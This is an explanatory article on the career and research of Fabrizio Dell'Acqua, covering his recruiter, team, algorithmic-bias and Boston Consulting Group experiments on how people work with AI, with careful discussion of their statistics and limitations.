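# Fabrizio Dell'Acqua: career and research on how people work with AI

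## Who is Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, and how did he get from Columbia to Harvard?

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua is a management researcher at Harvard Business School who runs experiments on how people work with artificial intelligence (AI). He is best known as first author of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a study with the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) that he published with McFowland and colleagues. The "jagged technological frontier" is their term for the uneven boundary between tasks on which AI helps people and tasks that seem about as hard but on which it makes their work worse. The phrase has spread well beyond the paper. For example, MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* is a dictionary-style entry on it.

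Dell'Acqua mostly studies knowledge workers, people whose jobs consist mainly of analysis, writing, design or judgement. Since 2023, his main studies have involved generative AI, which produces text or other content on request.

### Education and doctoral work

Dell'Acqua earned degrees in economics at Bocconi University in Milan and at London Business School. Before his doctorate, he co-founded several technology ventures and led their strategy and data science. These details come from his own biography, written early in his time at Harvard and reproduced in Coursalytics' *Fabrizio Dell’Acqua*, an entry in a directory of executive education. He does not name the ventures but says he has stayed involved with start-ups.

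Dell'Acqua earned a doctorate in management at Columbia Business School in New York. The dissertation, Dell'Acqua (2022), *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, which Columbia posted on 3 August 2022, consists of three experiments. In the first, AI agents and newly hired humans join "laboratory firms", small teams playing a game that depends on coordination. The second examines the sources of bias in AI and how managers can limit it. The third examines how an organisation can benefit from AI without the people who work alongside it reducing their effort. Overall, Dell'Acqua argues that how well a firm does with AI depends on how workers change their behaviour in response and how managers decide to use it, as well as on the system's technical quality.

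Columbia lists Bruce Kogut, a professor there, as Dell'Acqua's thesis advisor. Kogut also wrote *Super Mario Meets AI* with Dell'Acqua and Patryk Perkowski. That paper, on teams and AI agents, corresponds to the first chapter of the thesis. Bo Cowgill, an assistant professor at Columbia, worked at Google from 2003 to 2016, partly on economic research. His curriculum vitae of May 2026 includes Dell'Acqua among the doctoral students he has advised (Cowgill, 2026). Both can be true, because doctoral students commonly work with several professors and only one may be listed as the official advisor.

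Cowgill's role is clearest in the papers from 2020. *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, by Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and four others, reports a field experiment on where algorithmic bias comes from. Its abstract appeared in the proceedings of a conference on economics and computation. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Sandra Matz also published *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* that May in the American Economic Association's *Papers and Proceedings*.

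The grants for this early work were modest. The bias experiment received $20,000 from an innovation policy programme of the National Bureau of Economic Research and another $20,000 from Columbia's Richman Center. AI was Dell'Acqua's main research subject at Columbia, but he also worked on other topics. The largest award listed in his biography, $120,000 from the Kauffman Foundation, funded a trial of entrepreneurship as a way to help refugees, which he ran with Andrea Contigiani and two other researchers. He was also studying how people respond when chief executives take political positions, with Tommaso Bondi and Vanessa Burbano.

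### The Harvard laboratory and institute

Dell'Acqua's first job after his doctorate was as a postdoc at the Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard (LISH). He was there by 2022. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* cites his experiment with professional recruiters as a LISH working paper from that year, meaning a study circulated before a journal has reviewed and published it. The paper's title, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, is his phrase for when people stop checking an AI because it seems good enough to trust.

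The Laboratory for Innovation Science at Harvard (LISH) helps organisations with real innovation problems and studies the process. In *Transforming Innovation in a Digital World*, the lab says its first research goal is to test AI inside businesses, because discussion of what AI can do has run ahead of evidence from workplaces. It also wants to show companies how to adopt AI in ways that add to workers' abilities instead of replacing them.

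The laboratory belongs to the Digital Data Design Institute, or D^3, which opened in the year Dell'Acqua arrived. According to Harvard University's *Postdoctoral Fellow, Digital, Data, and Design Institute*, it started in the summer of 2022 with 12 labs. Dell'Acqua joined the steering committee of its working group on generative AI. In April 2026 the institute became the Harvard Business School AI Institute (HBS AI Institute). A job advertisement from the same month, Harvard University's *Managing Director, HBS AI Institute* (2026), describes it as the school's "central platform" for AI in research, teaching and business practice. The new managing director was to lead it out of its start-up years and establish it across the school.

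Much of the institute's research depends on companies. In November 2025 the HBS AI Institute (2025) announced a programme with Microsoft in which 14 organisations, including Nestlé, Mastercard and the law firm Clifford Chance, would take part in large field experiments and attend workshops based on the results. LISH has its own partners, and Harvard University lists BCG, Procter & Gamble, Microsoft, NASA and Harvard Medical School in an advertisement for a 2026–27 LISH fellowship. BCG and Procter & Gamble are the two companies in Dell'Acqua's best-known studies. A researcher fresh from a doctorate could hardly have set up experiments on that scale alone, and access to such companies is probably the most important thing he gained by moving to Harvard.

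The experiments also fit a view he brought from Columbia. In an interview for Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), Dell'Acqua compared AI with the arrival of electricity in American factories. Manufacturers first used electricity as a substitute for steam, with some benefit, and took about 30 years to reorganise production around it. He thinks knowledge work may need similar changes, including in how companies put teams together. He also said that trying AI is very common, but using it regularly is rare in some companies. Although the analogy with electricity proves nothing about AI, it explains why he studies teams and organisations as well as individuals.

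### What a postdoctoral post is

A postdoctoral researcher has finished a doctorate and holds a temporary research job, often as a step towards a professorship. The LISH fellowship advertised for 2026–27 involves working under professors Karim Lakhani and Jacqueline Lane and the laboratory's director, Ramona Pop, and does not require teaching. Harvard Business School offered $75,000 a year for a similar post, which lasted one year and could be extended for a second if funding and performance allowed.

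Faculty members lead their own research programmes, teach and help run the school. Cowgill, for example, has been on Columbia's faculty since 2016. He teaches MBA and doctoral courses, advises PhD students and has sat on hiring committees. Junior faculty at American research universities can usually also be considered for tenure, a permanent appointment, whereas a postdoctoral post alone does not offer that prospect.

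Dell'Acqua has stayed longer than the two years in that advertisement. The HBS AI Institute still described him as a postdoctoral researcher in spring 2026, roughly four years after he arrived, and he has also held the title of teaching fellow. No university appears to have announced a faculty post for him since. He has played a larger part in the research than his rank suggests. He is the first author of both of the large company studies and their corresponding author, the person who handles correspondence about a paper with the journal and its readers.

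### Collaborators and papers

Three people worked with Dell'Acqua on both company studies. Lakhani is a professor at Harvard Business School and chairs the HBS AI Institute. Ethan Mollick is at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. Hila Lifshitz is affiliated with both Warwick Business School in England and the Harvard institute.

The BCG study's other authors included Edward McFowland III of Harvard and Katherine Kellogg of the MIT Sloan School of Management. The study with the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, published as *The Cybernetic Teammate*, instead included Charles Ayoubi, now at ESSEC Business School in France, Lilach Mollick of Wharton, and Raffaella Sadun of Harvard Business School. In that paper, a "cybernetic teammate" is AI that supplies some of what a human colleague would. Sadun and Jorge Tamayo lead the institute's Digital Reskilling Lab, which,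 according to Harvard University, studies ways to retrain employees whose jobs digital technology is replacing.

Three of Dell'Acqua's co-authors on the BCG paper, Saran Rajendran, Lisa Krayer and François Candelon, gave BCG's own Henderson Institute as their address. BCG also provided the setting for the study and became a corporate partner of the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard under a multi-year agreement. However, Dell'Acqua and his colleagues acknowledge financial support only from the Harvard institute and the business school's research division. These ties gave BCG an interest in the study, but they are common in management research, where access to employees nearly always depends on the employer's goodwill, and they are not evidence that anyone bent the results.

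Publication has been slow by the standards of AI. The BCG study began circulating as a working paper in September 2023, less than a year after generative AI reached the general public, but it did not appear in the journal *Organization Science* until March 2026, according to the HBS AI Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). Much of the discussion of the study must therefore have drawn on a version that no journal had yet accepted.

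| Paper | First version | Partner organisation or participants | Publication status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* | 2020 | Programmers | Abstract in conference proceedings, 2020 |
| *Super Mario Meets AI* | By 2022, in the dissertation | Teams in a laboratory | Accepted by the *Review of Economics and Statistics* |
| *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* | 2022 | Professional recruiters | Working paper |
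| *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* | 2023 | Boston Consulting Group | *Organization Science*, March 2026 |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | 2025 | Procter & Gamble | *Organization Science*, 2026 |

Dell'Acqua also co-wrote *Novice Risk Work*, about junior staff who coach their seniors in generative AI. The bibliography page *Fabrizio Dell'Acqua* lists it in the journal *Information and Organization* in 2025.

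### How the experiments work

Most of these studies are field experiments, in which the researchers worked with real workers or in a real organisation, on tasks like those of the participants' jobs. *Super Mario Meets AI* is a laboratory experiment, in which the researchers chose the teams and the task themselves. This gave them more control but made the task less like people's actual jobs.

Both kinds rely on random assignment, meaning that chance decides who gets the AI. If a company offered an AI tool to all its staff and compared those who took it up with those who did not, the keenest and most technically able would probably come forward first, and they might have done better work anyway. With random assignment, the groups differ at the start only by luck, even in qualities nobody thought to measure, and with several hundred participants luck seldom produces a large gap. The people who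 work without the AI are the control group, and their results are an estimate of what the others would have done without it.

In the recruiter study, some participants got a more accurate AI than others, and a control group got none. Comparing one of the AI groups with the control group tests whether that AI helped, but the researcher has to compare the AI groups with each other to find out whether accuracy mattered.

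Preregistration means filing the study's design and planned analysis before collecting the data. It guards against selective reporting, which random assignment does not prevent. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a team measures 20 unrelated outcomes and the AI affects none of them, the probability that at least one will pass this test anyway is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A team that chose its outcome afterwards could report that one and leave out the other 19. With a plan on file, readers can check which outcome the team meant to test.

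A drop in a percentage can be reported in two ways. A fall from 80% to 60% is a fall of 20 percentage points, the difference between the two figures, but also a fall of 25%, because 20 is a quarter of 80. Accounts of one result in the BCG study differ in this way. In the journal abstract, Dell’Acqua and colleagues write that people using AI were "19% less likely" to reach a correct answer on one task, whereas MIT Sloan gives the drop as 19 percentage points. Starting from 80%, a 19% drop would leave about 65% of people with the right answer, and a drop of 19 percentage points would leave 61%.

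When graders score work on a scale, researchers often report an effect in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, about two thirds of people score between 4 and 6. An improvement of half a standard deviation would lift someone from the middle of the group to a score better than about 69% of it. Researchers can use the unit to compare studies whose graders used different scales, but a gain of half a standard deviation can be trivial on one task and valuable on another.

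## What did his early research find about people who work with algorithms?

Most of Dell'Acqua's early experiments examine how people change their effort when an algorithm takes over part of the job. In the best known, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), he argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because the people using it stop checking its output. The title comes from self-driving cars. If the car nearly always drives well, the driver stops watching the road and isn't ready on the rare occasion when the driver has to step in.

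### The model

Dell'Acqua starts with a simple mathematical model in which a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good enough to hire. A proportion p of all candidates are good enough. An AI gives each candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1, and good candidates tend to score higher than weak ones. The parameter a sets the strength of this tendency. The density of scores is a·s^(a−1) for good candidates and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for weak ones. When a = 1, the scores carry no information about the candidates, and as a approaches infinity, they become perfect.

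Once the recruiter sees the score, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the candidate is good:

P = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1−p)·(1−s)^(a−1)]

The recruiter can follow the score or check the candidate properly. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Checking reduces the payoff by C, which is less than 1/2, but always leads to the right decision, so it yields 1 − C. Following the score yields the probability that the score points to the right decision. Checking is therefore the better choice when P lies between C and 1 − C, which means the AI has left enough doubt.

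A better AI pushes P towards 0 or 1. This makes each unchecked decision safer, but the recruiter also leaves more decisions unchecked. If the second effect is larger, the recruiter and the AI together make more mistakes than before.

As an illustration (the numbers are not Dell'Acqua's), suppose that half of all candidates are good and that C = 0.1, so the recruiter checks whenever the score leaves them less than 90% sure. Out of 1,000 candidates, the model then gives:

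| Accuracy of the AI alone | Candidates left unchecked | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| 75% (a = 2) | 200 | 10 |
| 87.5% (a = 3) | 594 | 16 |
| 96.9% (a = 5) | 904 | 7 |

Replacing the 75% AI with the 87.5% one cuts the share of unchecked decisions that are wrong from 1 in 20 to 1 in 38. But it also triples the number of unchecked decisions, so mistakes rise from 10 to 16. Mistakes fall again only when the AI gets much better. Dell'Acqua describes this as a U-shaped relationship between the AI's precision and the precision of the final decisions.

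The recruiter in this example is behaving sensibly. After subtracting the effort of checking, they get 0.94 per candidate with the better AI and 0.91 with the worse one. The employer loses, because it suffers from the mistakes while the recruiter makes the effort to check. This is why Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might keep people attentive.

The model also implies that people who underrate an AI make better decisions, because they check more often. Both results depend heavily on the assumption that someone who checks is always right. Dell'Acqua argues that the basic tension would remain if effort improved decisions without guaranteeing correct ones. However, he acknowledges that his assumption rules out cases where the AI is more accurate than the person, and his experiment turned out to be one of them.

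### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters through a freelance platform. He paid their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 résumés for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, judging candidates only on mathematical ability. He built the résumés from an OECD survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew the right answer for each one.

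Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups. One group received the true answers but was told they came from an AI that was right more than 99% of the time. Two groups used real algorithms that were about 85% and 75% accurate, and the control group worked without AI. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They all assessed the first four résumés unaided, then practised on eight more with whatever help their group had, getting feedback after each of these 12 decisions. The remaining 32 résumés counted towards the results. Dell'Acqua preregistered the main analyses and dropped 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, which left 5,184 decisions.

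The table below shows the averages. For the groups with AI, each average is the control group's average plus the difference Dell'Acqua estimated after adjusting for the recruiters' characteristics.

| Group | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per résumé | Clicks per résumé | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 | n/a |
| 75% AI | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 | 53% |
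| 85% AI | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74% |
| "Perfect" AI | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 | 85% |

The score out of 10 takes confidence into account. Someone who is always right and always "extremely confident" gets 10, and someone who is always wrong and just as confident gets 1.

The paper's most famous finding is that recruiters with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI, as the theory predicted. But they were ahead by only one percentage point in correct decisions, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (p = 0.52). The evidence is stronger but still borderline on the ten-point score, where p is 0.06 or 0.05 depending on which characteristics Dell'Acqua adjusts for. He had preregistered both measures.

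The evidence on time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 30 seconds on each résumé, against 19 for those with the 85% AI, and a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Clicks, which show how much of a résumé someone opened, differed little. But recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long on each résumé as people with no AI, given the margin of error. The gap arose because recruiters with the weaker AI worked harder than those without AI.

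Dell'Acqua attributes the benefit of the weaker AI mainly to experienced recruiters, who were 3.1 percentage points more accurate with it than without AI. Less experienced recruiters gained only 0.4 points. With the perfect AI, less experienced recruiters gained more, improving by 16.8 points compared with 10.9 for experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua argues that experts rely more on their own judgement, which helps when the AI is often wrong and hurts when it never is. This explanation is plausible, but the subgroups are small and their margins of error overlap.

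### How well do the retellings match?

Many people know the experiment through *Co-Intelligence*, a book by Dell'Acqua's later co-author Ethan Mollick. Mollick writes that recruiters with high-quality AI became "lazy, careless, and less skilled in their own judgment", did not improve over time, and made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or no AI. Jason Collins quotes the passage in *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), a blog post about the study.

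Recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate got 74.4% of decisions right, compared with 72.3% for the control group, which had no AI, so if anything the AI helped a little. Their accuracy also rose by 3.5 percentage points between the first and second halves of the 32 résumés, compared with 2.7 points for the group with the weaker AI and 2.9 for the control group. Dell'Acqua did not test how well recruiters managed after the AI was taken away, so the study doesn't show whether using it affected their skill.

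After the practice round, recruiters who had the weaker AI improved no faster than anyone else. The HBS AI Institute calls the results "clear and striking" and says these recruiters learned the AI's weaknesses and improved. Dell'Acqua makes a similar claim about learning in his abstract. If they did learn something the other recruiters didn't, it must have been during the practice round.

### Should the recruiters have just followed the AI?

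Collins raises a more basic objection. If the AI is better than the recruiters, why would anyone want them awake?

The paper's numbers support him. On its own, the better AI would have been right about 85% of the time, but recruiters using it managed only 74.4%. Their interventions cost more than ten percentage points. Recruiters with the perfect AI lost about 15 points in the same way. Those with the 75% AI roughly matched it, after spending half as long again on each résumé as people with no AI. (Collins writes at one point that this last group would have reached 85% by doing nothing. That figure belongs to the better AI, and the right one is 75%, but the slip doesn't damage his argument.)

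Recruiters with the 85% AI overruled it on about 26 of every 100 résumés. Since they got 74.4% of decisions right overall, they must have been right in about 8 of those cases and wrong in about 18, which accounts for the losses. For the 75% AI, the same calculation gives 47 overrulings, 24 of them right, which would mean the recruiters caught nearly all of its 25 mistakes. That is unlikely for people who got 72% right on their own, so the 53% in the table may measure something narrower than simple agreement.

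Collins could not tell from the paper whether the AI would also outscore the recruiters on the ten-point scale, but he expected it to. A quick calculation suggests he was right. A recruiter who copied the 85% AI every time and always chose "extremely confident" would score 10 on 85% of résumés and 1 on the rest, an average of 8.65. Doing the same with the 75% AI would give 7.75. The real recruiters averaged 7.16 and 7.37, respectively.

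This doesn't change the finding that people spent less time on each résumé when they had the better AI, but it weakens the suggestion that a firm might want a worse one. For this task, the firm would have done best to use the 85% algorithm without the recruiters. Dell'Acqua's advice makes more sense for jobs in which people have information that the AI lacks. He also points out that in real hiring, applicants can tailor their résumés to get past an algorithm, which is a reason to keep a person involved. His recruiters faced no such applicants and had no extra information. They had to guess people's maths ability from a résumé, which is what engineers had built the algorithms to do.

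Collins also criticizes the instructions. Recruiters read that the better AI had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one had been performing "well" and had made "some mistakes". It is therefore unclear whether they reacted to the percentages or to the adjectives. If it was the adjectives, a company could keep the better AI and describe it less warmly. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about time and effort, which seems a fair reading of the tables.

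No journal has published the paper, and Dell’Acqua and colleagues still cite it as a working paper in their 2026 article on teamwork.

### When the AI joins a team

The recruiters worked alone, but in *Super Mario Meets AI*, Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski (2025) studied what happens when an AI takes a place in a team. They randomly assigned either an automated player or a new human player to "laboratory firms", teams that played on the Nintendo Switch console. Because any newcomer disrupts a team, the teams with a new human let the researchers separate the effect of the AI from the effect of losing a familiar partner.

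Teams did worse after an automated player replaced one of their human members, even though it was better at the game than the humans. The article came out in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in July 2025.

A team can get worse when one of its members gets better, because the result in a game like this depends on how well the players' actions fit together as well as on how good each player is. Two people who have played together for a while know who will do what. With an unfamiliar partner, both may go for the same task, or each may leave it to the other, and a fast player doesn't necessarily prevent that. In an earlier abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI*, the researchers explain that they expected automation to interfere with coordination and change how the remaining humans behaved. In the recruiter paper, Dell'Acqua cites the study for the idea that people who mistrust an AI may put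 in less effort with it than they would with a human partner.

People can put in less effort because they rely on AI too much to check its work, as in the recruiter model, or because they trust it too little, as may have happened with the game players. Kogut told Columbia Business School that replacing workers is only part of the question, and that firms also need to know whether people and AI can work together effectively. A console game can show that a stronger player may weaken a team, but not how long the damage would last in a company that had months to reorganise its work.

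### Engineers, managers and biased algorithms

Dell'Acqua took the two imperfect AIs for the recruiter experiment from an earlier study of the people who build algorithms. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked roughly 400 machine learning engineers to write programs that predicted people's maths scores from biographical details. Most of the engineers were on a university training course, and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people, for a total of about 8.2 million.

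The control group worked with data that left out some kinds of people, a flaw common in practice. A second group received data without this flaw. Two more groups got the flawed data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these two also got a plain-language guide to correcting the problem.

Biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. The researchers found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. But men's errors tended to resemble other men's, so averaging a man's program with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's. The reminder made predictions more accurate, mostly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. The guide reduced bias among engineers who understood it, but most did not follow it, and their programs ended up worse than those of engineers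 who had received only the reminder.

About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder, because an extra hour of work achieved more when the data were good. The recruiters, by contrast, had less reason to make an effort when their tool was better. Whether good technology makes people lazy seems to depend on whether it replaces their effort or makes it more productive.

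The other ethics study, *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism* (2020), was about the managers who decide whether to use an algorithm. In January 2020, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz surveyed US adults with management experience, about 500 in each of two experiments. Participants read business cases about using AI for hiring and for lending. In both cases, the AI treated groups unequally, but less so than the existing process did.

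In the first experiment, some participants also read an opinion article. An article presenting bias in AI as inescapable lowered their willingness to recommend the AI by 0.28 standard deviations, while one arguing that algorithms can be less biased than the people they replace raised it by 0.19. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity seems to explain part of the difference. The second experiment varied only how scientific an expert's report looked. A physicist's report with mathematical notation moved recommendations by 0.21 to 0.27 standard deviations more than a sociologist's report that made the same points in words, whether the report was for or against the AI. The choices were hypothetical and made in an online survey, so real managers with money at stake might react less.

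### What happens to skill when the AI goes away?

David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six co-authors at Google tested how well people work after using AI for a period and then losing it, which Dell'Acqua's recruiter study could not test. They describe the experiment in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper.

According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, the experiment involved 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms. Two thirds of them, chosen at random, received an AI drafting tool for three months. Google built the tool, ran the study and paid its direct costs, and the law firms draft patents for Google, so the company had an obvious interest in the outcome. But the attorneys who graded the work came from an independent firm and did not know who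 had used AI.

The AI improved the lawyers' drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, as Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. At the end of the three months, everyone corrected sample drafts without AI. Autor and Tanya Rodchenko write in Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* that senior lawyers who had used the tool showed better judgement than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, though more of them got strong scores and more got low ones.

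Autor told Lichtenberg that AI looks like "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". According to a Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), junior lawyers' drafts improved more with AI than senior lawyers' drafts did. The summary defines juniors as those with less than seven years' experience and puts the senior lawyers' advantage without AI at 0.45 standard deviations.

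The result for juniors is based on very few people. The preregistration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), allowed for up to 350 participants. The study enrolled 133, and only 91 completed all of it, as Nordqvist notes. According to the Korean summary, 24 junior lawyers took the test without AI, 7 of them in the control group. A comparison of 17 people with 7 could easily miss a real gain or loss in skill.

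## What did the experiment with Boston Consulting Group show?

In an experiment with Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants who had GPT-4 did better and faster work when developing a new product, but were more likely to give the wrong advice in a business case. The experiment tested how GPT-4's uneven reliability affects people at work. People use GPT-4 to draft press releases, divide markets into segments and read spreadsheets, and it is much more reliable at some of these tasks than at others, so no single figure shows how often it is right. Dell'Acqua could give recruiters such a figure in his earlier experiment, where they used an algorithm built for a single kind of decision.

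The final version was the lead article in the March–April 2026 issue of *Organization Science*. In *The March-April 2026 Issue Is Live* (2026), the journal's editor ranks it among the most important recent papers on AI and work.

### The idea of a jagged frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that AI doesn't always struggle with the same tasks as people. If a consultant ranked the tasks in a project from easiest to hardest, AI might fail at an easy one and help with a harder one. In 2023, for example, language models were surprisingly good at generating ideas, while some had trouble with basic maths.

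Workers cannot easily tell where the frontier lies. Language models have abilities their developers did not plan, and their wrong answers can be as believable as their right ones. The frontier also moves, since a new model may handle a task that the previous one could not.

The researchers define the frontier by how well people perform with AI, but others often use "jagged" to describe the abilities of the AI alone. In 2025, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, used "artificial jagged intelligence" for systems that are improving dramatically but still make simple counting mistakes. If a user notices and corrects such a mistake, the user may perform no worse than without the AI, even though the AI itself is weak at the task.

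### How the experiment worked

The experiment involved 758 early-career consultants, about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. Of these, 385 developed a product and the other 373 worked on the business case. Everyone first completed a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of their starting ability.

The researchers then randomly assigned the consultants to three groups. The control group continued without AI. The second group had access to the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, through a company platform that worked much like ChatGPT and recorded every exchange. The third group had the same tool, plus videos and documents giving an overview of how to write good prompts. Of the consultants with access to the AI, 97.6% used it at least once.

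Participants had reasons to try hard. Anyone who made an honest effort earned a form of recognition that counts towards BCG's annual bonuses, unless they performed in the bottom 5%. BCG also reported the results of the top 20% to their supervisors.

### Developing a shoe

The consultants in the product group started by inventing a drink without AI. They then planned a new shoe for a neglected market by working through 18 questions, which included proposing at least ten ideas, segmenting the market and writing a press release. The researchers had checked that GPT-4 gave useful answers to simple prompts on these questions, so they classed the questions as inside the frontier.

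MBA students graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used AI. The table gives the average results for both halves of the experiment.

| Measure | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe: questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe: minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Business case: correct answers | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
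| Business case: coherence out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Business case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues average the two AI groups for their headline figures. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the questions, a rise of about 10 percentage points, and their answers scored about 32% higher. They were also 25.1% faster on the first 17 questions. The speed figure excludes the last question because everyone had to stay until the time ran out, and that question was long enough to fill whatever time was left.

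The gain in quality was very large. Going by the rank statistics in the article, a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 would score higher than a randomly chosen one without it about 93% of the time, or 98% if the one with GPT-4 also had the overview.

The working paper of September 2023 put the gain in quality at about 40%, and the researchers do not explain why the figure later fell to 32%. The percentage depends heavily on who grades the answers. When GPT-4 graded the same answers, the gains were 17% and 19%. In points, they were almost as large as under the students' grading, but GPT-4 had given the control group 7.1 instead of 4.4, so a similar rise was a smaller percentage of the control group's score. When three design students with experience in footwear regraded all 18 questions, the gains were about 36% and 39%. The change from 40% to 32% is well within this range, so it does not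 suggest that the benefit was mostly an error.

The gain in creativity was smaller. Five design students, including those three, rated every shoe idea from the first question separately. Ideas from consultants with GPT-4 scored 11.7% higher than the control group's, and ideas from those who also had the overview scored 14% higher. These graders ignored spelling, grammar and whether the idea would make business sense, so much of the larger gain on the full task probably came from things other than originality, such as analysis and clear writing.

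### Did weaker consultants gain more?

According to the HBS AI Institute, consultants who ranked in the bottom half on the drinks task improved by 31% with AI, and those in the top half improved by 11%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI may narrow the gap between stronger and weaker professionals.

These percentages compare AI users' scores on the shoe task with their own earlier scores on the drinks task, and some of the difference would probably have appeared without AI. Good consultants who were in the bottom half because of a bad first task would tend to score higher on the second, and those who were in the top half through luck would tend to score lower. The drinks task predicted later performance poorly. Among consultants in the same experimental group, an extra point on it was associated with only about 0.17 of a point more on the shoe task. Comparing each half with the same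 half of the control group would be a better test of AI's effect.

The researchers also cite two studies with differing results. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI mainly helped less skilled customer service workers. Otis and colleagues found that among small entrepreneurs in Kenya, the stronger ones benefited from AI's advice while the weaker ones tended to do worse.

### The business case

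The other 373 consultants advised the chief executive of an imaginary company. They had a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. They first had to work out, without AI, which sales channel had the most potential for growth. In the main task, they had to work out which of the company's brands had the most potential and suggest how to improve it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues wanted a case that consultants would do well but that GPT-4 would get wrong if someone just pasted in the material. They started from the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews. Their version included a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed what the numbers meant, so finding the right brand required combining the two. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when it had the notes. The researchers tested and revised the tasks several times before the experiment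 to make sure it would.

Without AI, 84.5% of consultants picked the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. The shares with GPT-4 were 13.9 and 24.5 percentage points lower, an average difference of 19.2 points.

The 19% in the abstract is therefore a drop in percentage points, as the researchers write in the body of the article. Relative to 84.5%, the drop is about 23% (19.2 ÷ 84.5 = 0.227). The share of consultants who got the case wrong more than doubled, from 16% without AI (20 of 129) to 35% with it (85 of 244).

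Consultants who had seen the overview made the most mistakes and spent the least time on the case. This is only weak evidence that teaching people to write prompts makes them careless, because the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups was borderline significant (p = 0.08).

AI users' wrong answers were also more persuasive. BCG consultants and business students graded how clear and coherent each recommendation was, without knowing which brand was correct. Among people who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it, after adjusting for their backgrounds and earlier scores.

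This is a reason to be careful with the shoe results, which rest entirely on graders' opinions. The graders may simply have liked the way GPT-4 writes. Dell'Acqua and colleagues reply that differences in spelling and grammar do not explain the gain, and that graders from business and design agreed about it. They call this strong evidence that AI text did not fool the graders. It supports their view, but people from both backgrounds may like fluent prose, and the researchers list bias in subjective grading as a key limitation.

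### How much can one failing task show?

The researchers deliberately chose a business case that GPT-4 got wrong, but they could not know in advance whether the consultants would catch the mistake. The consultants were working in their own field with their bonuses at stake, and they were free to ignore the AI. Most people in the control group solved the case without AI, yet many of those who used it got the case wrong. This is good evidence that AI can harm the work of skilled people, and it fits Dell'Acqua's earlier idea of falling asleep at the wheel.

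The experiment cannot show how often AI makes consultants' work worse. To find that out, researchers would have to draw tasks at random from their ordinary work and count how many were done worse with AI. The results are consistent with a share of 2% or 40%. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single task is an inherent limitation, but argue that even one such task can do disproportionate damage if people trust AI too much. That is true when the rest of a project depends on the task, as when a team chooses the wrong brand and then plans its launch. A firm deciding where to allow AI would still want to know how common such tasks are.

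The frontier is also jagged only if the two tasks are equally hard for people, and they may not be. The researchers designed the tasks to be similarly complex, but different consultants did each one and graders judged them in different ways. The clearest evidence of unevenness is in the business case, where AI improved the argument but worsened the conclusion. The preregistration covered the design, outcomes and main analyses but did not mention a jagged frontier, so the concept is best read as an interpretation of the results rather than a prediction that the experiment confirmed.

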